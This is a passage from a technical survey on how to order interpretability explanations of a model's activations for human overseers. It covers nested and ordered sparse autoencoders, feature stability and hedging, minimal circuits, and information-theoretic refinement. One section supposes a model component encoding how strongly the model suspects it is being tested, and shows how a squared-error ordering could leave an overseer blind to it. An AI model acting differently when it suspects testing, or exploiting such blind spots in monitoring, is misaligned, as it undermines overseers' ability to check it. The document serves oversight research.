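Developers can adjust the trade-off between absorption and the quality of the model's predictions. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each nested size's error by the number of latents that size added, the model's predictions from the reconstructions became about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption increased. Using three nested sizes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly, but clearly worsened both the predictions and the scores for how well a label predicts a latent's activity.

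*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that absorption generally gets worse as dictionaries grow on the benchmark SAEBench, with the Matryoshka SAE as the exception. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models were trained with a Matryoshka loss.

The theory behind nested dropout covers little of this. *SAE++* (2026) studies a simplified Matryoshka loss in which all directions are at right angles and each prefix rebuilds whatever lies in the space its directions span. Principal components would solve that version, because the best subspace of each size contains the smaller ones. But Gemma-2-2B's activations have only 2,304 entries, so 2,304 independent directions can rebuild everything, and the second prefix has 6,144 directions. Any useful order beyond the first prefix therefore has to come from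 the limit on active latents, which the simplified version leaves out.

The loss does not guarantee that broad concepts come first, either. *HiPACE* (2026) shows that such a guarantee needs an extra assumption even in a toy model whose smallest prefix is a single latent. The small inner levels can also be affected by hedging, a distortion that *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes and the next section explains.

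### Each prefix against a dictionary of its own

The scores above are for the whole dictionary, but an overseer who stops early needs the first part to be good by itself. Bussmann and colleagues tested this by comparing each nested part of a Matryoshka SAE of 36,864 latents with a separate BatchTopK SAE of the same size and the same average number of active latents.

| Latents in the nested part | Average active per token |
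|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 29 |
| 36,864 | 32 |

The separate SAEs explained more of the variance than the nested dictionary at each size. They also did less damage to the language model's predictions, but this advantage shrank as the nested part grew. The nested dictionary therefore compared worst on prediction in its smallest part, which an overseer would read first.

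On an average token, 22 of the 32 active latents belong to the first sixteenth of the dictionary, and the other ten come from the remaining 34,560 latents. An overseer who learned only the 2,304 labels in that first sixteenth could therefore read more than two-thirds of the active latents on a typical token.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, developed Matryoshka SAEs independently and found a more favorable result for nesting. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. They also tried sorting an ordinary SAE's latents by average squared activation, which takes less compute. With either method, the first 16,000 latents of the largest dictionary reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary SAE trained at that size.

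The first 16,000 latents of a sorted 32,000-latent dictionary did even better. Peter and Søgaard suggest this is probably due to splitting, where a very large dictionary spreads each concept over more latents and makes each latent less useful. It is unclear why separate SAEs did worse in their experiments but better in Bussmann and colleagues'. The experiments used different layers, and Peter and Søgaard trained on only 50 million tokens.

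Peter and Søgaard also asked a language model to predict each latent's activations from its written label. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.74 for the innermost level and 0.57 for the outermost, so the labels an overseer reads first are more reliable. Their Matryoshka SAEs scored below ordinary ones overall, but Bussmann and colleagues found the two about equal on a similar test.

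### One position for every latent

Five nested sizes give only a rough order. An overseer who can read only twenty labels never gets past the first group, where the loss treats all 2,048 latents alike. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) return to nested dropout and make every latent a possible cutoff. They call the result an Ordered SAE.

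Their theorem assumes that a true dictionary generates the data exactly. Each activation is a sum of at most $m$ of the dictionary's directions with positive strengths, and every set of at most $2m$ directions is linearly independent. The theorem states that only the true dictionary, with its latents ordered from most to least frequent, minimises the ordered loss.

The proof first shows that any minimiser of the ordered loss also minimises the ordinary loss on the full dictionary. An earlier uniqueness result then implies that the minimiser must be the true dictionary, possibly shuffled. The last step rules out shuffling by assuming the frequency order rather than deriving it from the loss.

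The order seems to follow how much error each latent removes, which matches frequency only when the strengths are similar. For example, two concepts might have directions at right angles, with one present on 10% of tokens at strength 1 and the other on 5% at strength 3. Leaving out the first adds 0.1 to the average squared error, while leaving out the second adds 0.45, so the loss is lower with the rarer concept first. This ordering would help an overseer, because a rare but strong concept would not have to come last.

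The uniqueness result also requires a lot of data. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a version that relies on a special set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the size of the dictionary and $k$ is the number of active latents. With only 16 latents and three active at a time, that is 940,800 examples.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 true features, five of them active at a time. A score of 1 in the first two columns below means perfect agreement with the truth.

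| Model | Match with true features | Match with true order | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The low error surprised Wang and colleagues, because an ordered loss should restrict what the SAE can learn. On a second artificial dataset, the Ordered SAE did have a higher error than the others, though it still recovered more of the order.

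### Whether a second training run gives the same list

An overseer can't treat a list of the top twenty latents as a fact about the model if the list depends on the random seed used in training. Wang and colleagues trained nine SAEs per method, each with 4,096 latents, on Gemma-2-2B. They matched the latents between every pair of runs and computed the rank correlation between their positions. The correlation was close to 0.8 for Ordered SAEs. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed sizes, it was near zero within the first group of 128 latents, as expected, and about 0.5 after that.

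Even with a rank correlation of 0.8, latents in a list of 4,096 typically shift by about 750 places (root mean square). The early latents may move less, because their directions matched well between runs, while later latents' directions matched much worse. Over the whole dictionary, directions matched less well in Ordered SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs.

Agreement scores fell by a further 0.1 to 0.2 or so when Wang and colleagues trained one SAE on the Pile and the other on Dolma, two text collections, using the small model Pythia-70M. When both SAEs started from the same random values, their orders agreed almost perfectly. But the later latents had barely moved from their starting positions, so much of that agreement probably came from the shared start.

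In unordered SAEs, the set of latents itself also varies between runs. Song and colleagues cite an overlap as low as 30% between runs of standard SAEs, but they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that stability depends greatly on the sparsity level, $k$. About 64% of latents were stable across runs at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$, and almost none at $k = 256$.

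How often a latent was active poorly predicted whether it would reappear. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, frequency alone scored 0.61, while a combination of six statistics from a single run scored 0.87. Sorting a dictionary by frequency therefore does not reliably put the reproducible latents first.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Groups of them often covered the same small subspace in every run but divided it up differently each time. An overseer could perhaps trust such a group as a unit, even if the labels of its individual latents change.

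Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find a reusable set of features to read first. They train a Matryoshka SAE and score each latent in its smallest reconstruction by its effect on the language model's next-token loss, calculated as the latent's activation times the slope of the loss along its direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, copy its encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze them and train everything else from scratch. They repeated this process for seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two.

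As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling gave a new SAE a random core of the same size. Training drove the random core's activity towards zero, while the selected core stayed in use, so the 197 selected directions are useful. But each round starts with the previous round's choices in place, so surviving several rounds is weaker evidence than rediscovery in independent runs would be. A latent's threshold and its effect on the reconstruction can also change even when its encoder direction is frozen.

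The core was also less stable with fewer active latents per token, which would be easier to read. With 20 to 80 active latents, few selected latents carried over from one round to the next. Carryover was substantial only at 160 and 320, and training collapsed at 640. Martin-Linares and Ling used 320, far more than most overseers could read for each token.

### An order chosen for each input

All these methods fix one order for the whole dictionary. A matching-pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead chooses a new order for each input. It starts with the full activation as the residual, the part still unexplained, and repeats two steps. It finds the dictionary direction that best matches the residual, then subtracts as much of that direction as the residual contains. If $r$ is the residual, $d$ the chosen direction with length 1, and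 $c$ the amount subtracted, then

$$\|r - c\,d\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - c^2.$$

The error therefore never rises as the list gets longer. If the squared length of an activation is 25 and the first three amounts are 4, 2 and 1, the error falls to 9, then 5, then 4. A reader can stop after any step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the number of steps can change after training. A TopK SAE has no guarantee that the error won't rise, and in Costa and colleagues' experiments, its reconstructions could get worse when it used more latents than in training.

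The choice is greedy, though, so it can miss the best pair of latents, which need not include the best single one. Each latent after the first describes what the earlier ones left over, so its label may be misleading when read on its own.

Costa and colleagues tested mostly vision models, where matching pursuit explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. They also used artificial data in which some broad concepts contained narrower ones. Ordinary SAEs showed absorption on this data. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it but distorted the relations between concepts at the same level. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the relations within each level, unless the concepts overlapped heavily.

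The result was different on the small language model GPT-2, where *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of SAE. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions, but it had clearly more absorption and splitting than a plain TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret. Evidently, an order that removes error quickly is not always one that a person can use.

An order over the whole dictionary shows an overseer which labels to learn and check in advance, and the same labels then apply to every input. The overseer can then use a separate order for each input to see what to read first. A latent that is active once in a million tokens will probably come near the end of the dictionary's order, but it can be at the top of the input's order on the one token where it matters. An overseer looking for rare misbehaviour therefore has reason to want both orders, and to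 avoid using the dictionary's order to decide what to skip.

### Trees and graphs

Some SAEs from 2026 replace the single list with a hierarchy that the reader can follow from broad latents to narrow ones. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE gives each narrow latent at most one broader parent. A latent with a parent can be active only when its parent is, so if a broad latent is inactive, everything below it is inactive too. This addresses the "Lily" problem within each branch, though the concept might still appear in another branch or in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

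Two latents can be active together without one being the parent of the other. In one of Cao and colleagues' dictionaries, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the usual test counted a latent for political words as its child. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of almost any other latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both parent and child to point towards the child's concept. They estimate that concept's direction with a classifier trained on the raw activations.

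With 24,000 latents on GPT-2, the Tree SAE was about as good as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption, rebuilt activations more accurately, and found many more pairs that met both conditions. But it had more latents that were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the second condition.

A tree can also be too strict, because it allows each latent only one parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that some latents need several, and that forcing them to have one hides part of what they mean. Bussmann and colleagues' tree viewer had this problem. It showed only the most similar parent when a latent had several possible ones, to keep the picture simple.

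Shen and colleagues' method compares whole sets of parents for each latent. It accepts a set only if the parents together account for much of the latent's contribution and adding the latent still reduces the reconstruction error further. Training then moves the part of the latent's direction shared with its parents back to them, which reduces absorption. On artificial data with a known structure, the method recovered every set of parents exactly.

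The resulting graph has no loops, so its latents can still be put in a single list with every parent before its children. But a reader who wants to understand a latent with three parents has to read all three first, which can push the most specific latents far down the list.

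## The case that each budget needs its own explanation

An overseer with a small budget may do best with broad, approximate units, and one with a larger budget with precise ones. If the precise units don't extend the broad ones, no single list can match the best explanation at every budget. Information theory has exact examples of this, and similar failures occur in feature dictionaries and circuits.

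### Describing one number

Suppose a message describes a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reader's loss is squared error. With one bit, the best message gives the sign. With two bits, the best message identifies which of four regions contains the number, with boundaries at −0.98, 0 and 0.98. Because 0 is still a boundary, the sender can give the sign first and then add the second bit.

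The best three-bit message has eight regions, and Equitz and Cover put their boundaries at 0 and at about ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. The old boundary at 0.98 now falls inside the region from 0.50 to 1.05, so a reader who knows only that the number is in that region can't tell which of the original four it was in. To make the best use of three bits, the sender must know in advance that the reader will read all three.

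Long blocks of Gaussian numbers avoid this problem, but an explanation that an overseer reads once is more like the single number. The loss in this example is small, however. If the sender keeps the four regions and splits each as well as possible, the error rises by about 1%, from 0.0345 to 0.0348.

### A failure that long blocks do not fix

Equitz and Cover also give a source that is not refinable at any block length. It produces the symbols 1, 2 and 3, where 2 has probability $p$ and the other two are equally likely. The error is the distance between the guess and the truth, so guessing 1 when the truth is 3 is an error of 2.

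Take $p = 0.1$. A reader with almost no information should usually guess 2, because that guess is never wrong by more than 1. A reader with more information should commit to 1 or 3, since the truth is rarely 2. Equitz and Cover's formulas give the following optimal descriptions at two error levels:

| | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.844 | 0.403 |
| Bits per symbol | 0.02 | 0.31 |
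| How often the guess is 1, 2, 3 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Chance that the truth is 2, after a guess of 2 | 11.1% | (never guessed) |
| Chance that the truth is 2, after a guess of 1 or 3 | 8.9% | 10% |

A coarse description can be refined without loss only if someone who has just the fine guess could produce the coarse one. After either fine guess, the chance that the truth is 2, the middle symbol, is exactly 10%. No one can use the fine guess alone to produce a coarse guess after which that chance is 11.1%. The coarse description therefore contains a little information about the middle symbol that the fine one leaves out, so a sender who starts with the coarse description wastes some bits.

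This happens when $p$ is below $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.17. Above that value, the best description uses all three symbols at every error level, but refinement can still fail. Equitz and Cover prove that it works between errors $D_1$ and $D_2$ if and only if

$$(1 + z_1)(1 + z_2) \le 2, \qquad z_i = e^{R'(D_i)},$$

where $R'$ is the slope of the rate-distortion function, with the rate measured using natural logarithms. The slope is steeper for finer descriptions, so $z$ is smaller. With $p = 0.2$, an error of 0.675 gives $z = 0.6$, an error of 0.533 gives 0.5 and an error of 0.217 gives 0.2. The sender can refine the first description into the third without loss, because $1.6 \times 1.2 = 1.92$, but not into the second, because $1.6 \times 1.5 = 2.4$. An order that is ideal for a short budget and a long one can therefore fail at a budget in between.

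### Feature hedging

A similar conflict arises when an SAE has too few latents for the concepts it has to represent. *Feature Hedging* shows that training then mixes related concepts into one latent, because reconstructing two concepts roughly can give a lower error than reconstructing one exactly.

Suppose that $f_1$ is the direction for computer code and $f_2$ is the direction for Python. They have length 1 and are at right angles. Python never appears without code, so an activation is one of three things: $f_1$ with probability 0.3, $f_1 + f_2$ with probability 0.1, or zero. An SAE with a single latent has to choose one direction, which can be written as $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. The reconstruction is the part of the activation that lies along this direction, so the average squared error is

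$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the error on code in other languages, and the second is the error on Python. If the latent is exactly $f_1$, then $\theta = 0$ and the error is 0.100, all of it from Python. The error is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or $\theta \approx 17°$. The latent is then about $0.957 f_1 + 0.290 f_2$, and the error is 0.070.

If the budget allows a second latent, the directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ together reconstruct both kinds of activation exactly. But if the list has to begin with the mixture, no second latent can make the reconstruction exact, because SAE latents can only have non-negative strengths. If $f_1$ points right and $f_2$ points up, the two activations lie at 0° and 45°. Non-negative amounts of two latents can only produce directions between those latents, so one latent must be at or below 0° and the other at or above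 45°. The mixture is at 17°, so it can't be part of any exact pair.

| First latent | Error with one latent | Lowest error with two |
|---|---|---|
| Code ($f_1$) | 0.100 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.070 | 0.025 |

No first latent is best at both budgets. These figures and the argument about the second latent are new here, but they use the set-up in *Feature Hedging*, which plots the loss for one latent. The result depends on the ban on negative strengths. If they were allowed, the mixture together with any other direction in the same plane could reconstruct both activations. Negative strengths would also make the labels harder to read, because an overseer would have to subtract concepts as well as add them.

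In the paper's other toy experiments, mixing occurred even when neither concept contained the other. When two concepts tended not to occur together, the single latent included a negative amount of the second. When they tended to occur together but could also occur separately, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing. The penalty made no difference when the second concept appeared only with the first. Independent concepts did not mix in the latent, but the SAE's constant term absorbed the average contribution of the concept that had no latent.

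### Hedging in real dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* measures hedging in language models by making two copies of a trained SAE, adding 64 latents to one copy, and training both on the same further 250 million tokens. If the old latents contained parts of the concepts that the new latents represent, the old latents' directions should shift as they lose those parts. The score is the size of this shift along the new latents, minus the shift expected along 64 random directions.

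On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but every SAE tested still showed some. The number of latents active per token affected hedging much less than the width did.

In one case, the researchers took an SAE with 8,192 latents and added one more, which responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in those links. Its label might not have changed, but its direction had included part of the narrower concept. An overseer who has studied the latents of a small dictionary may therefore need to check them again after the dictionary grows.

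Nesting the levels of a Matryoshka SAE prevents absorption, in which a specific latent stops a general one from activating. But it increases hedging in the latents that an overseer reads first, because the innermost level is in effect an SAE with few latents.

The proposed remedy is to give the inner levels less weight in training. Absorption subtracts some of a narrow concept from the broad latent's encoder, while hedging adds some, so a suitable weight can make the two roughly cancel. In a toy model with one broad concept and three narrow ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect result.

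On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels, from 128 latents to 32,768, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. A factor of about 0.75 gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32. The SAE trained with this factor beat both an ordinary SAE and an unweighted Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, on finding concepts with a few latents, and on one test of removing chosen concepts, and it also did well on absorption. Higher factors gave better results on a second concept-removal test, which should measure much the same thing, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. One weight per level also can't cancel both errors for every concept, because the right balance can differ between concepts.

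Despite hedging, Matryoshka SAEs did well in a later test with known features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 features, many correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They trained several kinds of SAE with only 4,096 latents, too few to give each feature its own. The Matryoshka SAEs were the best at matching the true features and detecting when they were present, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. These scores average over the whole dictionary, so the innermost latents could still be worse than the rest.

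### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary extends a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their cosine similarity to the smaller SAE's latents, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They called a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding a novel latent usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions. The other latents overlapped with the smaller SAE's latents, and adding them usually made the reconstructions worse because they then included the same information twice. To use these latents, the researchers had to remove the similar ones from the smaller SAE.

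Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smallest dictionary was similar to it. The other 879 replaced latents from the smallest dictionary. An overseer who moves from the smaller dictionary to the larger one therefore can't just read the novel entries, because many of the labels they have already read have new versions.

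In some cases, one latent in the larger dictionary combined several from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it describes a blue square with two active latents. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent and shares none of its latents with the smaller dictionary. Training favours the combinations because they are sparser, although they contain no new information.

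The better dictionary depends on what the budget limits. An overseer who has to learn every label in advance would prefer the dictionary with six labels, while one who can look up labels but has time for only one per input would prefer the dictionary with nine.

To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a dictionary of 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE describes each latent as a sum of about four entries, on average, from its own dictionary of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the labels of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

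The meta-SAE's entries closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the small dictionary seems to provide parts for the large one. This somewhat supports a coarse-to-fine explanation, because an overseer could read "scientist" and "German" before "Einstein". But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary's directions, so the short descriptions omit much of what its latents represent.

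Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and that their methods can't determine which size a task needs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) shows that separate training runs at the same size also learn different features, so some of the mismatch between sizes may have nothing to do with size. Leask and colleagues' results show that separately trained dictionaries don't nest, but a nested dictionary of similar quality might still exist.

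### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

For circuits, even the word "smallest" needs a definition. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. They illustrate them with a toy network that takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. Its six components compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

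The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The network combines all six components with this operation. Two equal values cancel out, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if its own components combine to give $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
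| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The second example shows how a search can get stuck. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is enough. The third example breaks no matter which components are removed, yet it is twice the size of the smallest circuit and shares no components with it. Two overseers could therefore each receive a circuit with no redundant parts and find that the two circuits have no components in common.

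The toy network also has no order of adding components that keeps the circuit faithful at every length, although Hadad and colleagues don't use it to make this point. It has a faithful circuit of every size from one to six. The only one with a single component is $v_1$, and the only faithful way to extend it by one is to add $v_6$. Adding any third component then breaks the circuit. Faithful circuits with three components exist, such as $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, but none contains both $v_1$ and $v_6$. An overseer of this network doesn't need to read past $v_1$, but in a real model, where a short circuit is only approximately right, an overseer would have reason to continue and could find that the next component makes the explanation worse.

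Stronger kinds of minimality generally take more checks to find. With $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log_2 n$ checks. Going through the components once and removing each one that isn't needed takes $n$ checks. Repeating this until nothing more can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but can take about $n^2/2$ checks. For 1,000 components, the three methods take about 10, 1,000 and up to about 500,000 checks.

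### Circuits with guarantees

A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that with such a test, a single pass of the search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network fails this condition, because adding $v_2$ to the faithful circuit $v_1$ makes it unfaithful.

They also prove that a demanding enough test is monotonic. The test requires the circuit's output to stay close to the model's for every input in a continuous range, such as every slightly altered version of an image. The output must also stay close for any values that the components outside the circuit could take on a range of inputs at least as wide. The proof also assumes that any values the components can take separately can occur together. This probably rarely holds exactly in a deep network, because later components compute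 their values from earlier ones.

A monotonic test also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness, so every faithful circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest collection of components that does this is the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues' algorithm lists the small blocking sets first and finds the smallest collection that includes a member of each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this collection, so if the collection passes the test, it is a smallest circuit. In their experiments, some circuits from the single pass were already as small as this collection.

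Most circuit searches check faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared this kind of search with one that uses verification software to prove that a circuit matches the model throughout a range of inputs. They tested small image networks, in which a component is a neuron or an image filter. In this table, robustness is the share of circuits that stayed faithful over the whole range.

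| Dataset | Sampled: components | Sampled: robustness | Proved: components | Proved: robustness | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The sampled searches took less than a second on average. A circuit that an overseer can trust throughout the range needed 2% to 26% more components, so the extra reading is modest compared with the extra computing time. Current verification software can't yet provide these guarantees for the largest models, which are the ones overseers most need to check.

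### When features depend on each other

In a perceptron or a neural additive model, each input feature contributes to the total separately, and one ranking gives the smallest sufficient explanation at every threshold. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study what happens when some terms depend on several features at once:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T} f_T(x_T)$$

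Each $T$ is a small group of features, and $f_T$ is a network that sees only that group.

A small example shows why a single ranking can fail. Suppose that features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1, that unrevealed features could be either 0 or 1, and that the model computes

$$F = 3a + 4bc.$$

Revealing $a$ guarantees a total of at least 3. Revealing $b$ or $c$ alone guarantees nothing, but revealing both guarantees 4. If the decision needs a total of 3, the smallest explanation is $a$. If it needs 4, the smallest explanation is $b$ and $c$, without $a$. Ranking by importance worked for Bassan and colleagues, but it doesn't work here because the value of $b$ depends on whether the reader also knows $c$.

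Revealing another feature never weakens the guarantee in this example, so the test is monotonic. Monotonicity therefore makes a small explanation easier to find but doesn't ensure that the best explanations nest. The best circuits can also fail to nest if one component approximates what two others compute exactly.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard even when each group has at most a fixed number of features. This puts it in the same complexity class as the problem for general neural networks.

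They also describe two cases that are easier to solve. In the first, the groups overlap so little that they stay small even after those that share features are merged. Their algorithm bounds how much each merged group could lower the total, then uses an optimiser to choose the features. The example above belongs to this case, since $a$ is in one group and $b$ and $c$ are in another. The algorithm can find the best explanation at each threshold, but it has to choose a different set of features each time.

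The second case uses a stricter test, in which a shared feature can take a different value in each group. Suppose an explanation reveals two features and leaves a third, which two groups depend on, free to be 0 or 1. One group contributes −2 if the third feature is 0 and 3 if it is 1, while the other contributes 3 if it is 0 and −2 if it is 1. The true total is 1 either way, so the explanation is sufficient. Under the stricter test, both groups can contribute −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the explanation fails. Any explanation that passes is sufficient, but it may be longer than necessary.

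Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets, using models with terms for pairs of features. Where the groups barely overlapped, their explanations were smaller on average, on all nine datasets, than those from dropping features one at a time. On German credit data, these explanations used 31% of the features, while dropping features one at a time left 66% or 55%, depending on the order. The stricter test gave the smallest explanations on only four of the nine datasets. When they allowed groups of up to four features on bike-rental data, the models became more accurate, but the search became much harder to complete.

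## The case that the order should follow the overseer's question

An explanation can have stages that each build perfectly on the one before and still leave the information an overseer most needs until the end. The refinement theorems rely on a measure of a short description's error, usually squared error. Minimising squared error gives priority to whatever varies most, but the part of a model's state that matters for safety may vary very little.

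### Three independent components

Suppose a model's internal state consists of three independent Gaussian components with variances 16, 4 and 1, and the total error is the sum of their squared errors. A sender who describes many states together can divide the squared error in any component by four with each bit used to describe it. The next bit should therefore always go to the component with the largest remaining squared error.

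The first bit goes to the first component and reduces its error from 16 to 4. The first two components are now tied, so each gets one of the next two bits, which reduces both errors to 1. The third component gets none of these three bits. If it represents how strongly the model suspects it is being tested, an overseer who reads at most three bits per state learns nothing about that suspicion.

In this order, the error in the third component falls to 0.25 only after six bits. A list that starts with the third component reaches 0.25 after one bit. The table compares the two orders, assuming that the second list then describes the other components by squared error.

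| Bits read | Squared-error order: errors | Total | Third component first: errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | 16, 4, 0.25 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2, 2, 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 6 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |

After six bits the lists are equally good, so the choice between them matters only to readers who stop earlier.

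An overseer could also express the priority as a weight. If errors in the third component count 64 times as much as errors in the others, the first bit goes to that component. Weighting only rescales a Gaussian number, so the new order is again the best possible at every budget. The theorem therefore supports one ideal list for each choice of weights, but it doesn't determine which weights an overseer should choose.

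### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, builds the overseer's question into the measure itself. Let $X$ be the model's internal state, $Y$ the answer to the question and $T$ the explanation. The best explanation solves

$$\max_T\; I(Y;T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;T) \le \lambda,$$

where $T$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$. The budget $\lambda$ limits how much the explanation can contain about the state, and only information about the answer counts in its favour. If the answer depends only on the third component in the example above, the best explanation describes that component and nothing else, at every budget.

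This is close to the logarithmic loss described in an earlier section. *On the Relevance-Complexity Region of Scalable Information Bottleneck* (2020) defines an explanation's relevance as the entropy of what the reader wants to know minus the reader's remaining loss. Under logarithmic loss, this difference equals $I(Y;T)$, the mutual information between what the reader wants to know ($Y$) and the explanation ($T$). But the theorem that every discrete memoryless source is refinable under logarithmic loss doesn't apply here, because it assumes the sender knows the answer. An explanation of a model has to be made from internal states that may contain only partial information about the answer.

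### Refining the answer to one question

If the question stays the same and only the budget grows, the best short explanation is sometimes exactly the start of the best long one. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, show that this always holds in three cases:

- The state and the answer are jointly Gaussian.
- The state determines the answer completely.
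- The state and the answer each have only two possible values. Their proof covers two stages of explanation.

The proof of the second case uses an odd explanation, although the case sounds like the one an overseer would hope for. The explanation gives the full answer with some probability and is blank otherwise, and longer explanations are blank less often. Charvin and colleagues find this solution uninteresting. It also exposes a weakness of the bottleneck as a model of oversight. The bottleneck counts only information about the answer, so a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" without reasons scores at least as well as one with reasons. An overseer who wants to check the reasons has to include them in the question.

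For other cases, Charvin and colleagues give a geometric test. Each possible message in an explanation leaves the reader with a probability for every possible state. With three states, these probabilities are a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. If the short explanation is part of the long one, the reader's beliefs after a short message are a weighted average of the beliefs after the long messages that extend it. Every point for the short explanation must therefore lie inside the shape whose corners are the points for the long one. The converse also holds, as long as no long message's probabilities are a weighted average of the others'.

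Equitz and Cover's three-symbol source fails this test because no average of the reader's beliefs after the two fine guesses equals the reader's beliefs after a coarse guess.

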